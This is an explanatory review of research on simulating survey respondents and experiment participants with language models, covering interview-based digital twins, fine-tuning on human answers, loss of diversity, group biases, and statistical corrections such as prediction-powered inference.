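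Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to help with at least a third of the psychology experiments. These include studies of risk aversion and a gambling game in which the payouts of different options are related, so people can learn about one option from another. To check whether larger models only needed training on such data, the researchers trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the human choices. On four of the five hardest experiments, the largest models were still not reliably better than the smallest. The same training did make the largest models better than the smallest on two easier experiments, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Risk aversion may be hard to predict partly because people's own attitudes to risk change from one session to the next.

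### Newer assistants

All these results come from base models answering multiple-choice questions. Most researchers simulate people with instruction-tuned models, which usually produce less varied answers. Ziems and colleagues chose base models partly to avoid this problem, so the gains they found may not carry over to instruction-tuned models.

Park and colleagues simulated the same people with GPT-4o and with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt contained only demographic traits, accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 56.2% with GPT-4o to 60.4% with Claude Opus 5.5. Always giving the most common answer would be 59.3% accurate, so GPT-4o did worse than this baseline and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better.

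However, the simulated population became less varied. The standard deviation of Opus 5.5's answers was only 70% of the human one, whereas GPT-4o's answers had varied almost as much as people's in this test. Even when the overall spread is normal, there can be too little variety within groups. The researchers also gave GPT-4o more elaborate instructions, so the change of model may not be the only cause.

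More reasoning didn't help either. In a trial with 64 of the participants, raising Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from medium to maximum made it produce about 12 times as much text, but its accuracy stayed at 72.4%.

Other comparisons suggest that size brings limited gains. In Kumagae and Kaneko's tests, GPT-5.4 covered the range of real respondents better than its smallest version, but its simulated people clustered more closely around typical ones. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 predicted Taiwanese survey answers slightly better than the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Ziems and colleagues cite a study of 45 models by Hu and colleagues, in which the gains from scale shrank among larger models. Newer and larger models seem to improve the typical answer more reliably than the variety of answers.

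### Two hours with each person

Using a better model does not supply facts about a person that the prompt leaves out. In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues had 1,052 US adults talk for about two hours each with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions about their childhood, work, health, money and politics, and an average of 82 follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

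The participants then completed the General Social Survey and a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers compared simulations based on the interview transcript with simulations based on four other kinds of prompt. These are the results on the General Social Survey:

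| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The interview simulation with Opus 5.5 scored 88% relative to this consistency. The study's original version reported 85%, a better-known figure that *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* still cites. The interview takes Opus 5.5 half of the way from the accuracy of always giving the most common answer to human consistency, and the interview and survey answers together take it two-thirds of the way. This is still a much larger improvement than switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 brought.

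The interview helps the model in at least two ways. It states the answer to about one in ten survey questions, even though the researchers had removed questions that closely resembled those in the interview. For about four in ten, it gives the model a basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work.

A much shorter interview might be nearly as useful. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. It was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, so the way people speak seems to matter little.

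The richer prompts also made the simulated population more varied and its opinions less tidy:

| Measure | Demographic traits | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

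The richer prompts closed about 60% of each gap, but the simulated people remained too alike and too ideologically consistent.

Interview and survey answers made the simulated respondents more recognisable as individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* had reported that simulated respondents resemble a generic person more than the one they represent. Park and colleagues found the same when they used only demographic traits. In a test with 200 participants, these simulations agreed with the real person on 61% of answers and with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, on 75%. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person on 73% and with the generic simulation on 64%.

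None of this helped with the economic games. Within each game, the correlation between simulated and real choices averaged 0.11 with the richest prompts, compared with 0.44 between the participants' own choices two weeks apart. The simulations stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. They were also too predictable. The interview simulations repeated 89% of their choices when run a second time, while the real participants repeated only 53%. A two-hour conversation evidently reveals much more about people's opinions than about how they behave when money is at stake.

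### Which groups benefit

Predictions could improve on average and still be less accurate for some groups. Park and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between the groups that Opus 5.5 predicted best and worst. The last column shows the corresponding difference in how consistently people repeated their own answers. All figures are in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Demographic traits | Interview | Survey answers | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
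|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Family income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The ideological gap shrank reliably only when the prompt included survey answers. The interview alone had little effect on this gap, even though it included direct questions about politics. Interviews narrowed the gaps across education and income levels, but widened the gap across racial groups from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

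The interview raised overall accuracy by nine points and improved predictions for every racial group, but the racial gap grew because some groups gained more than others. The new gap is about as large as the gap in how consistently people in different groups answer the survey, so it may partly reflect that difference. Still, the results don't support the hope that interviews make simulations equally accurate for all races.

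The education figures are based on few people with little schooling. Adults who had not finished high school made up only 2.3% of the sample, compared with a target of 10.6%.

### Predicting answers on other subjects

Park and colleagues' survey condition is easier than many real uses of digital twins, because the prompt left out only the questions the model had to answer. It still contained most of the General Social Survey, including questions on related subjects. Other large tests gave much weaker results. The twins Ahn and colleagues studied captured very little of what distinguishes individuals, and Pew Research Center's twins exaggerated group differences despite having people's earlier answers. Those studies used different questions and measures, and the twins in Ahn's study ran on older models, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

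*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tested a model on questions that its prompt covered less directly. The data came from 1,206 people surveyed after Taiwan's 2024 election. For each person, the prompt contained demographic traits, including party, and answers to 28 questions. The model had to predict the person's answers to 14 other questions, each related to at least one of the 28. The prompt also stated how the whole population had answered those 14 questions.

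The study compared three language models with a random forest, a conventional method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest used the same traits and answers but also learned from about 960 other respondents who had answered the 14 questions.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
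| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

The best language model was 5.5 points more accurate than always predicting the most common answer, and the random forest was 11.7 points more accurate. The language models' average accuracy was highest, at 67%, on which party would best improve welfare, a question people answer largely according to party loyalty. It was lowest, at 23%, on where people stood on an eleven-point scale from Taiwanese independence to unification with China, which the random forest predicted correctly 56% of the time.

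The paper suggests that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. However, two of the three models gave answers that varied more than the real ones, which does not look like hedging. The models may instead have inferred strong positions from people's party loyalties. Many people almost certainly gave the same answer, since the random forest was right so often on an eleven-point scale.

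Decision trees, a conventional method, also did well in the American study. Park and colleagues trained them on other participants' answers to each question, and they reached 72.6%, compared with 69.3% for Opus 5.5 with the same kind of survey information. Opus 5.5 matched the trees only when it was also given the interview.

Trained on answers from only 200 people, the trees reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview simulation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reported a similar break-even point. A researcher who already has survey data on everyone in a sample could therefore ask 200 of them a new question and predict the others' answers about as well without a language model. The language model is most useful when nobody has answered the new question yet.

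### Training on human answers

A developer can also change the model itself, by adjusting its parameters until its probabilities match people's answers. One common way to measure the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q), summed over the options

Here p is the share of a group that chose an option and q is the model's probability for it. If a group splits 60/40 on a policy and the model predicts 90/10, the loss is 0.31. The loss falls to zero only when the model also predicts 60/40, so this kind of training penalises a model for underestimating the minority's share.

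Training on individual answers can have the same effect, but only if many people share each description. Otherwise the model can learn to be certain about each person's answer.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) lists several models of both kinds. SubPOP was trained on the answer distributions of groups of Americans, and Cao and colleagues trained models in a similar way on populations around the world. Socrates was trained on 2.9 million individual responses from social science experiments. On studies it had not seen, its answers matched human distributions 26% better than its base model's did. But in Ahn and colleagues' tests, its simulated people still varied too little and barely resembled the individuals they represented.

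Centaur, published by Binz and colleagues in 2025, applies the same idea to human choices in Psych-101. Critics such as Bowers and colleagues object that language models often violate the limits of human cognition. For example, a person forgets earlier rounds of a long experiment, but a model has them all in its prompt. A model can therefore predict many choices correctly without making them as people do. The training experiment by Ziems and colleagues, which also used Psych-101 but did not test Centaur, partly supports this concern because larger models did no better where people and models use different shortcuts.

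Imam's own model is a commercial product whose weights and training data are not public. It was trained on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries. Given a country's overall result on a question, it predicts how a particular group's result will differ. For example, if half the country supports a policy, the model might estimate that 56% of young people do.

Imam tested it on 278 new questions, almost all from survey series represented in its training data. On average, 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones. The error was 5.1% for a statistical method that applied each group's usual departure from the average, and 5.6% for giving every group the national result. The national result was therefore already quite accurate, and the model reduced its error by about a fifth.

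Without this training, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of group differences about as well as Imam's model. On questions whose wording did not appear in the training data, Opus 5.5's error was 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model. On surveys newer than Imam's base model, both Claude models also had lower errors than the national result (3.7% to 3.9%, against 5.1%).

This seems to conflict with Ratto's finding that leading models estimated group opinions less accurately than the survey average did. The results probably differ because Imam gave the models the national result and asked them only to adjust it. Language models may contain a fair amount of information about how groups differ but need human data to estimate the overall level correctly.

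In a second test, Imam's model predicted how passengers would react to a planned metro closure, and its predictions depended heavily on the starting point. When it started from a standard transport estimate, it predicted that 11.8% of affected riders would change their behaviour. Without that estimate, it predicted 45%, and its answers hardly varied with the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows how accurate the lower figure is.

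### Better alignment, less variety

Training on people's answers can also make different cultures look the same. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small instruction-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries, then tested the models on other respondents.

Their alignment score measures how closely each persona's answer matches that of the real person. Their diversity score measures how much answers differ between personas from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses on rating scales. Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but diversity collapsed:

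| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Different answers per question before | Different answers per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Real people | 37.9 | | 3.6 | |

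After training, some models gave the same answer to a question for almost every persona, whether from Nigeria or New Zealand. That answer was not always the most common one among real respondents. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of real respondents answered "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

Comparing the models with real people makes the loss look somewhat worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which hides any variety in a model's probabilities. Real people also disagree for reasons that no persona includes, so even perfect predictions of typical answers would score below 37.9. But both problems apply equally to the models before training, and those models scored far higher.

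A simple formula helps to explain the collapse. If a model always gives its best estimate for each profile, and those estimates are perfect, then

simulated standard deviation ÷ human standard deviation = √(share of variance that the profile explains)

The detailed European personas of Suchecki and Florès explained 19% of the variance in real answers. A model that made the best possible single guess from each persona would therefore produce answers with only 44% of the human standard deviation (√0.19). Training that rewards accurate single answers pushes a model towards this limit. To restore the missing variety, the model has to draw its answers at random in realistic proportions or be given more information about each person.

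Another experiment by Park and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' answers and tested it on others. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, training raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in the study. Across eight measures of distortion, including the four in the table above, this model typically closed 69% of the gap between the demographic simulation and real people. A model trained the same way with only demographic traits in the prompt reached 62.2% accuracy and typically closed 28% of the gap. The model given interviews and survey answers still predicted the same answer for nearly everyone in the economic games.

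Training can also help one population at another's expense. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports an attempt to improve how Bielik-11B, a Polish model, simulated the five demographic groups it had simulated worst, all of them American. The model was trained on each group's most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion, then tested on how important God is in people's lives, on a scale from 1 to 10.

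The average error for the five target groups fell by 16.8%, so the training carried over to a new subject. But the model had mostly learned to give higher numbers. This reduced the error by 10.4% for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, but raised it by 50.2% for Chinese groups, whose most common answer is 1. The five groups with the largest errors after training were all Chinese and aged 50 or over. The average change across all untargeted groups was small enough to be due to chance, so checking only that average would have missed the harm to Chinese groups. The same method increased Qwen3-4B's error for four of its five target groups.

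More diverse training data may reduce this problem, but not predictably. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the Nigerian group that the models matched least well. Training on all 14 countries improved the results for three models and worsened them for the other three. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data worsened the results for all six.

### The need for data from the people being simulated

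All three approaches depend on information from the population a researcher wants to simulate. Larger models need text by or about these people, interviews need their time, and fine-tuning needs their survey answers. Such data are scarcest for many of the groups that models already portray badly.

A shortage of survey data limited these studies. Ziems and colleagues required at least 30 respondents for each combination of traits, which left only 17 countries and territories from the World Values Survey. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* excluded 9 of its 72 demographic groups because each had fewer than ten people. It also had to compare a Polish model with Slovaks, because the latest completed wave of the survey did not include Poland.

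Interviews could fill some of these gaps, but Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the first round alone, interviewed only in English and still recruited too few people with little education. Researchers need answers from a group's members both to train a model on the group's views and to measure how badly the model misrepresents them.

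## What the biases do to research findings

Researchers usually want to learn more from a survey than an average, such as whether young and old people differ, whether polarisation has grown or whether a message changes minds, and how certain they can be of the answer. Errors in simulated answers carry over into these conclusions and sometimes become larger.

### Plausible averages, wrong relationships

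In an early demonstration, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*) gave GPT-3.5 the traits of 7,530 ANES respondents, including party and ideology. They asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly each person felt towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party, and collected about 30 answers per persona. The test favoured the model because the survey was well known, American and conducted before GPT-3.5's training data ended.

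The simulated averages looked plausible. They were all within one standard deviation of the human average, a generous margin, and the groups were in mostly the right order. But the simulated answers varied too little, especially those about racial and religious groups, and they made the country look more hostile than it is. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. Such errors were 10 to 20 points.

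Bisbee and colleagues then ran regressions, which estimate how strongly each trait is related to an answer when the other traits stay the same. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of these had the opposite sign. A researcher who relied on the simulation would have got the direction wrong for about 15% of the relationships. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate.

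The simulation would also have misled anyone planning a new survey. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of partisans needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ change)²

In the human data, the preference grew by 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so a survey would need 129 people to detect this change. In GPT-3.5's answers, the change was 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, which suggests that 16 people would be enough. A real survey of 16 people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the change. (The exact calculation gives slightly higher sample sizes than the formula.)

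The results also depended on the prompt's wording and the date it was run. Leaving politics out of the persona greatly increased the errors on political groups. Writing "I am" instead of "You are" reduced the exaggerated polarisation but made the answers less accurate overall. The researchers ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. An answer of 20 in April corresponded on average to 23 in June and 34 in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell what had changed, or rerun the old version once the company withdrew it.

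Newer models still understate variation and exaggerate differences between groups. GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporean answers had only about a quarter of the spread of the human answers, and GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans. When party is the only trait in a regression, its coefficient is that gap, so a gap twice the real size doubles the estimated effect of party.

Better predictions of individual answers would not necessarily solve the problem. Even small errors can badly distort a regression if they are related to the trait under study, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give $50 to a charity on average, but a model predicts $55 for Democrats and $45 for Republicans. If the groups are equally large, the average error is zero, but the predictions show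 a false $10 difference between the parties. The paper cites a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's yes-or-no labels were 90% accurate. A regression on these labels was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### More respondents, same bias

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate might vary by chance if the researcher drew another sample. Its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many respondents halve it. This works for simulated respondents too, but the interval then describes the model's answers and not the public's. Suppose 50% of the public supports a policy, but a model's simulated respondents support it 53% of the time:

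| Simulated respondents | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Contains the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 43.2% to 62.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 53% | 49.9% to 56.1% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 53% | 52.0% to 54.0% | No |
| 100,000 | 53% | 52.7% to 53.3% | No |

The estimate is three points off in every row. The interval is wide enough to include the true value with 100 respondents, but far too narrow with 100,000. Simulating 100,000 respondents may cost less than a few hundred real interviews. The intervals are even narrower if the simulated answers vary too little, because an interval's width also depends on the standard deviation.

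When a researcher tests for a difference between two groups, even a small bias that affects one group more than the other becomes statistically significant once the simulated sample is large enough. In the largest test of this kind that Hullman and colleagues describe, Cui and colleagues used language models to simulate 156 published studies in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. Although some of those effects may be real but too small for the human sample to detect, a method that finds effects this often is little help in deciding whether one exists.

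### Choosing the settings that give the right answer

Silicon sampling has no standard method, and Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much a researcher's choices matter. The first experiment simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins ran the simulation with 252 combinations of settings, varying the model (nine in total, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B), the temperature or level of reasoning, the amount of demographic detail and how the questions were divided between prompts.

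Among the real people, the two scores correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but the correlation fell to 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and to −0.18 at 1.5.

A selective researcher could therefore report that belief in a just world goes with a racial preference, that it goes with the opposite preference, or that the two are unrelated. Every choice behind these results would be easy to defend in a paper, and readers would see only one of the 252. Psychologists already know that trying several analyses of human data and reporting the best one produces false findings. With simulated people, a researcher can also generate new data for every attempt at very little cost.

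The human benchmark in this experiment was uncertain, because 85 people are too few to measure a correlation precisely. When Cummins split them into random halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, the median error was 0.24, almost the same as the simulations' 0.26. Much of the difference between the simulations and the human result may therefore be noise in the human data. But this noise can't explain why simulations of the same 85 people differed so widely from one another. The range was just as large among the combinations that ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

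In a second experiment, Cummins returned to the third study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 filled in a missing item from each person's ANES answers. The pattern of associations in GPT-3's output, recalculated for this test, correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins repeated the task on 500 of the respondents, using four newer models in 66 combinations of model, settings and prompt. The 53 combinations that produced enough usable answers had correlations with the human pattern ranging from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the combination used, a researcher could have concluded that the method works well or that it fails.

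Reusing the best settings everywhere doesn't solve this, because combinations of settings that ranked individuals more accurately on the just-world questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the two questionnaires. Cummins recommends deciding in advance what the sample must reproduce, reporting the results of all plausible settings, and using one part of the human data to choose between them and another part to test the choice.

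The last step needs a large human sample. The combination that worked best on half of the 85 people closely matched the human correlation there (0.169 against 0.165), but on the other half it gave −0.02 when the human correlation was 0.357. The combination that worked best on half of the 500 ANES respondents scored 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other.

### Consistent but wrong

Scientists often repeat a study to check whether its result is reliable. A 2026 study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr shows why this check means less for silicon samples. The researchers repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, according to *Consistently Wrong* on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). Together these contained 11,648 respondents and 123 survey variables.

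The researchers compared three ways of generating the respondents. The simplest used one prompt to generate a whole batch, the second generated respondents one after another, and the third created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample. The table shows how often results passed a test of consistency between waves.

| Source of respondents | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
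| One prompt for the whole batch | 0.59 |
| One respondent after another | 0.75 |
| Diverse personas first, then expansion | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best method was almost as repeatable as a human survey. But agreement with the human answers remained below 0.50 for nearly all the synthetic samples, and the better methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. Age, sex and broad preferences were fairly stable from week to week, but relationships between variables were much less stable.

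Repeating a synthetic survey, like repeating a simulation of a society, can rule out chance but does not remove the model's own bias. If a company reruns its survey every month and always gets the same answer, it has learned that the software is stable, but the answer may still be biased.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for using simulated respondents comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, such as two versions of a vaccination message, and compare their answers. A message's treatment effect is the difference in the average answer between participants who saw it and those who did not.

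The largest test is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. It covered 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants, according to the economist Steve Bickley. GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical people, along with the experimental texts and questions, and estimated how those people would respond. An earlier version, which Cummins summarises, covered 476 treatment effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were, on average, at least as accurate as human forecasts.

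Memory of published results is unlikely to explain the high correlation. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a similarly high correlation for a set of unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. Combining the predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

GPT-4 can predict effects even though its simulated people are poor copies of real ones, because many of its errors cancel out in the subtraction:

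treatment effect = average with the message − average without it

Suppose an experiment compares two messages that support a policy, using a scale from 0 to 100:

| | No message | Message A | Message B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 52 | 55 | 2 | 5 |
| Simulated people | 62 | 66 | 72 | 4 | 10 |

The simulated averages are 12 to 17 points too high, but the model correctly predicts that both messages work and that B works better. Differences between individuals don't matter here, because an average effect depends only on how much people move on average. The simulated effects are twice the real ones, but this doesn't reduce the correlation between the two.

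This last error is realistic, since GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Researchers could halve the predictions, but they need human experiments to know that two is the right factor, and it may be different for another topic or model. If they don't correct for the error, they will plan experiments that are far too small. When a simulation doubles the effect and halves the standard deviation, the effect looks four times as large relative to the noise, so the calculated sample size is a sixteenth of what the experiment needs.

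Predicting a result also differs from simulating people. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts. A researcher choosing which of ten messages to test may do as well by asking a model for a forecast as by simulating a thousand readers.

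### Where the predictions fail

When a model is used to estimate a message's effect, its errors cancel only if they are the same with and without the message. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 ways of encouraging people to believe in climate change, support climate policy or take action. Li and Ji had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) answer as each participant, and compared them with two ordinary regression methods fitted to human answers.

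The language models' individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale and the regressions' by 23 to 24, so the two looked almost equally realistic. But the language models' errors in the treatment effects were about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. The simulated effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (a correlation of 0.10).

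Making the answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added examples of similar people's answers to the prompt, errors in individual answers fell, but errors in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A different prompt, which told the model to reason through a theory of environmental values, reduced the errors in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations. However, it raised the correlation between belief and action in GPT-4o-mini's answers to 0.75, from 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.11 among real people. The prompt that predicted effects best was therefore a poor choice for studying the link between belief and action.

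The models made larger errors in predicting people's actions than their beliefs. When the researchers reversed a message's argument, the predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. The models seem to predict action from attitudes, although people who change their minds about the climate often do nothing about it.

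Field experiments, which measure behaviour in everyday settings, are harder to assess. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* notes low correlations for them in the GPT-4 study. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics research. The model had more trouble with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments were already published, the model's training data may have included some of the results.

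Models are also worse at predicting how an effect differs between groups, for example whether a message persuades women more than men. In the GPT-4 study, correlations were low for effects that depended on gender or ethnicity. *The AI interviewer* cites a version of Cui and colleagues' work in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of such interactions. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models often got the direction of an effect right, but the effect's size and how it varied between people depended on the model.

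An interaction is a difference between two differences:

interaction = effect among women − effect among men

When researchers compare a treatment's effect on women and men, a constant error in the model's responses still cancels out, but an exaggerated difference in how the two groups react does not. Models often exaggerate or erase such differences. Noise in the human data also contributes to the low correlations. With two equally large groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect, so even perfect predictions would match the human estimates less closely for interactions than for average effects.

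A model's estimate of the average effect can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. Bickley reports that the GPT-4 study found somewhat higher accuracy for White and Republican samples, although models usually describe Republicans' opinions less accurately than Democrats'. Both findings can hold because a model that misjudges Republicans' opinions may still correctly predict how much a message changes those opinions.

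### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Researchers can often use inaccurate predictions safely if they also interview some real people. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis, concludes that simulated people can replace real ones only if they reproduce human behaviour without error, and should otherwise supplement a human sample. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) introduced sociologists to prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining data from human participants with language models' predictions.

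The researcher interviews a random sample of the population and has the model predict the answers of these people and of a much larger group from the same population. The interviews show how far off the model is on average, and the researcher corrects for that error:

corrected average = average prediction for the large group + average of (real answer − prediction) among the interviewees

Suppose the model predicts an average of 62 for the large group and 61 for the 1,000 interviewees, whose real average is 52. The model's average for the interviewees is 9 points too high, so the corrected average for the large group is 62 − 9 = 53. This is one point above the interviewees' real average because the predictions suggest that, by chance, the sample contains slightly too many people with low scores.

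If the predictions are mostly noise, this adjustment does harm. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies it by a number, λ:

corrected average = real average + λ × (average prediction for the large group − average prediction for the interviewees)

Setting λ = 1 gives the same formula as before, and setting λ = 0 uses only the interviews. The method chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so λ is near 0 when the model's predictions are useless. The human answers keep the estimate centered on the true value, and the predictions only reduce its random error.

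How much it helps depends on r, the correlation between predicted and real answers across individuals. The predictions account for a share r² of the variance in people's answers, and the interviews have to average out only the rest. With unlimited simulated answers and the best λ, the sample is as informative as a human sample of size

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r²)

For 1,000 interviewees, this gives:

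| Correlation with real answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1,006 |
| 0.3 | 1,099 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 |

Correlations in the upper rows are common. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.28 in Suchecki and Florès's European study, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached only about 0.08 within countries in Chuyao Wang's study, even with labelled scales. At a correlation of 0.3, an unlimited supply of simulated answers is worth 99 more interviews. Most of that gain comes from the first 10,000 simulated answers, which raise the effective sample to 1,089.

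Results in practice have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues recount that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample to at most 11,275. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 37 opinions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another large US survey. For the large group, they used over three million people from the American Community Survey, which records traits such as age, education and income. These are the average gains in effective sample size:

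| Source of predictions | Health | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical model trained on the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, because a model can predict answers fairly well without helping to show how those answers depend on education or race. Language models were more competitive on questions with little earlier data. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted individual answers about as well as a statistical model trained on data from 1,000 people.

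The correction works only if the interviewees represent the same population as the large group, the researcher measures everyone's traits in the same way, and the model has not learned from the interviewees' answers. It does not help with people who refuse to take part. If those who distrust institutions decline the survey, the interviews will measure the model's error among more trusting people, and the corrected average will still be wrong. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has interviewed enough people to measure the error reliably still needs the simulation.

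The method can also improve estimates of treatment effects, and *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software for dividing a budget between human participants and model predictions. Some questions benefit more than others, so *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys to estimate which new questions will be hardest to correct. Researchers can then ask more people about those.

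### Why small groups gain least

A correction based on the whole sample can leave large errors in a small group. Suppose a model's predictions average 5 points too high for 95% of the population and 15 points too high for the other 5%. The average error is 5.5 points. Subtracting it from every prediction leaves the majority's average 0.5 points too low and the minority's 9.5 points too high.

The minority therefore needs a correction based on its own members, and a survey of 1,000 people contains only about 50 of them. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with their answers, these 50 people give about as precise an estimate as 55 would without the model. If half of them support a policy, the margin of error falls from about 13.9 to 13.2 points, which is still too wide for most purposes. The correlation is also likely to be lower within the group than in the whole population,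 where it partly reflects the model's ability to predict differences between groups.

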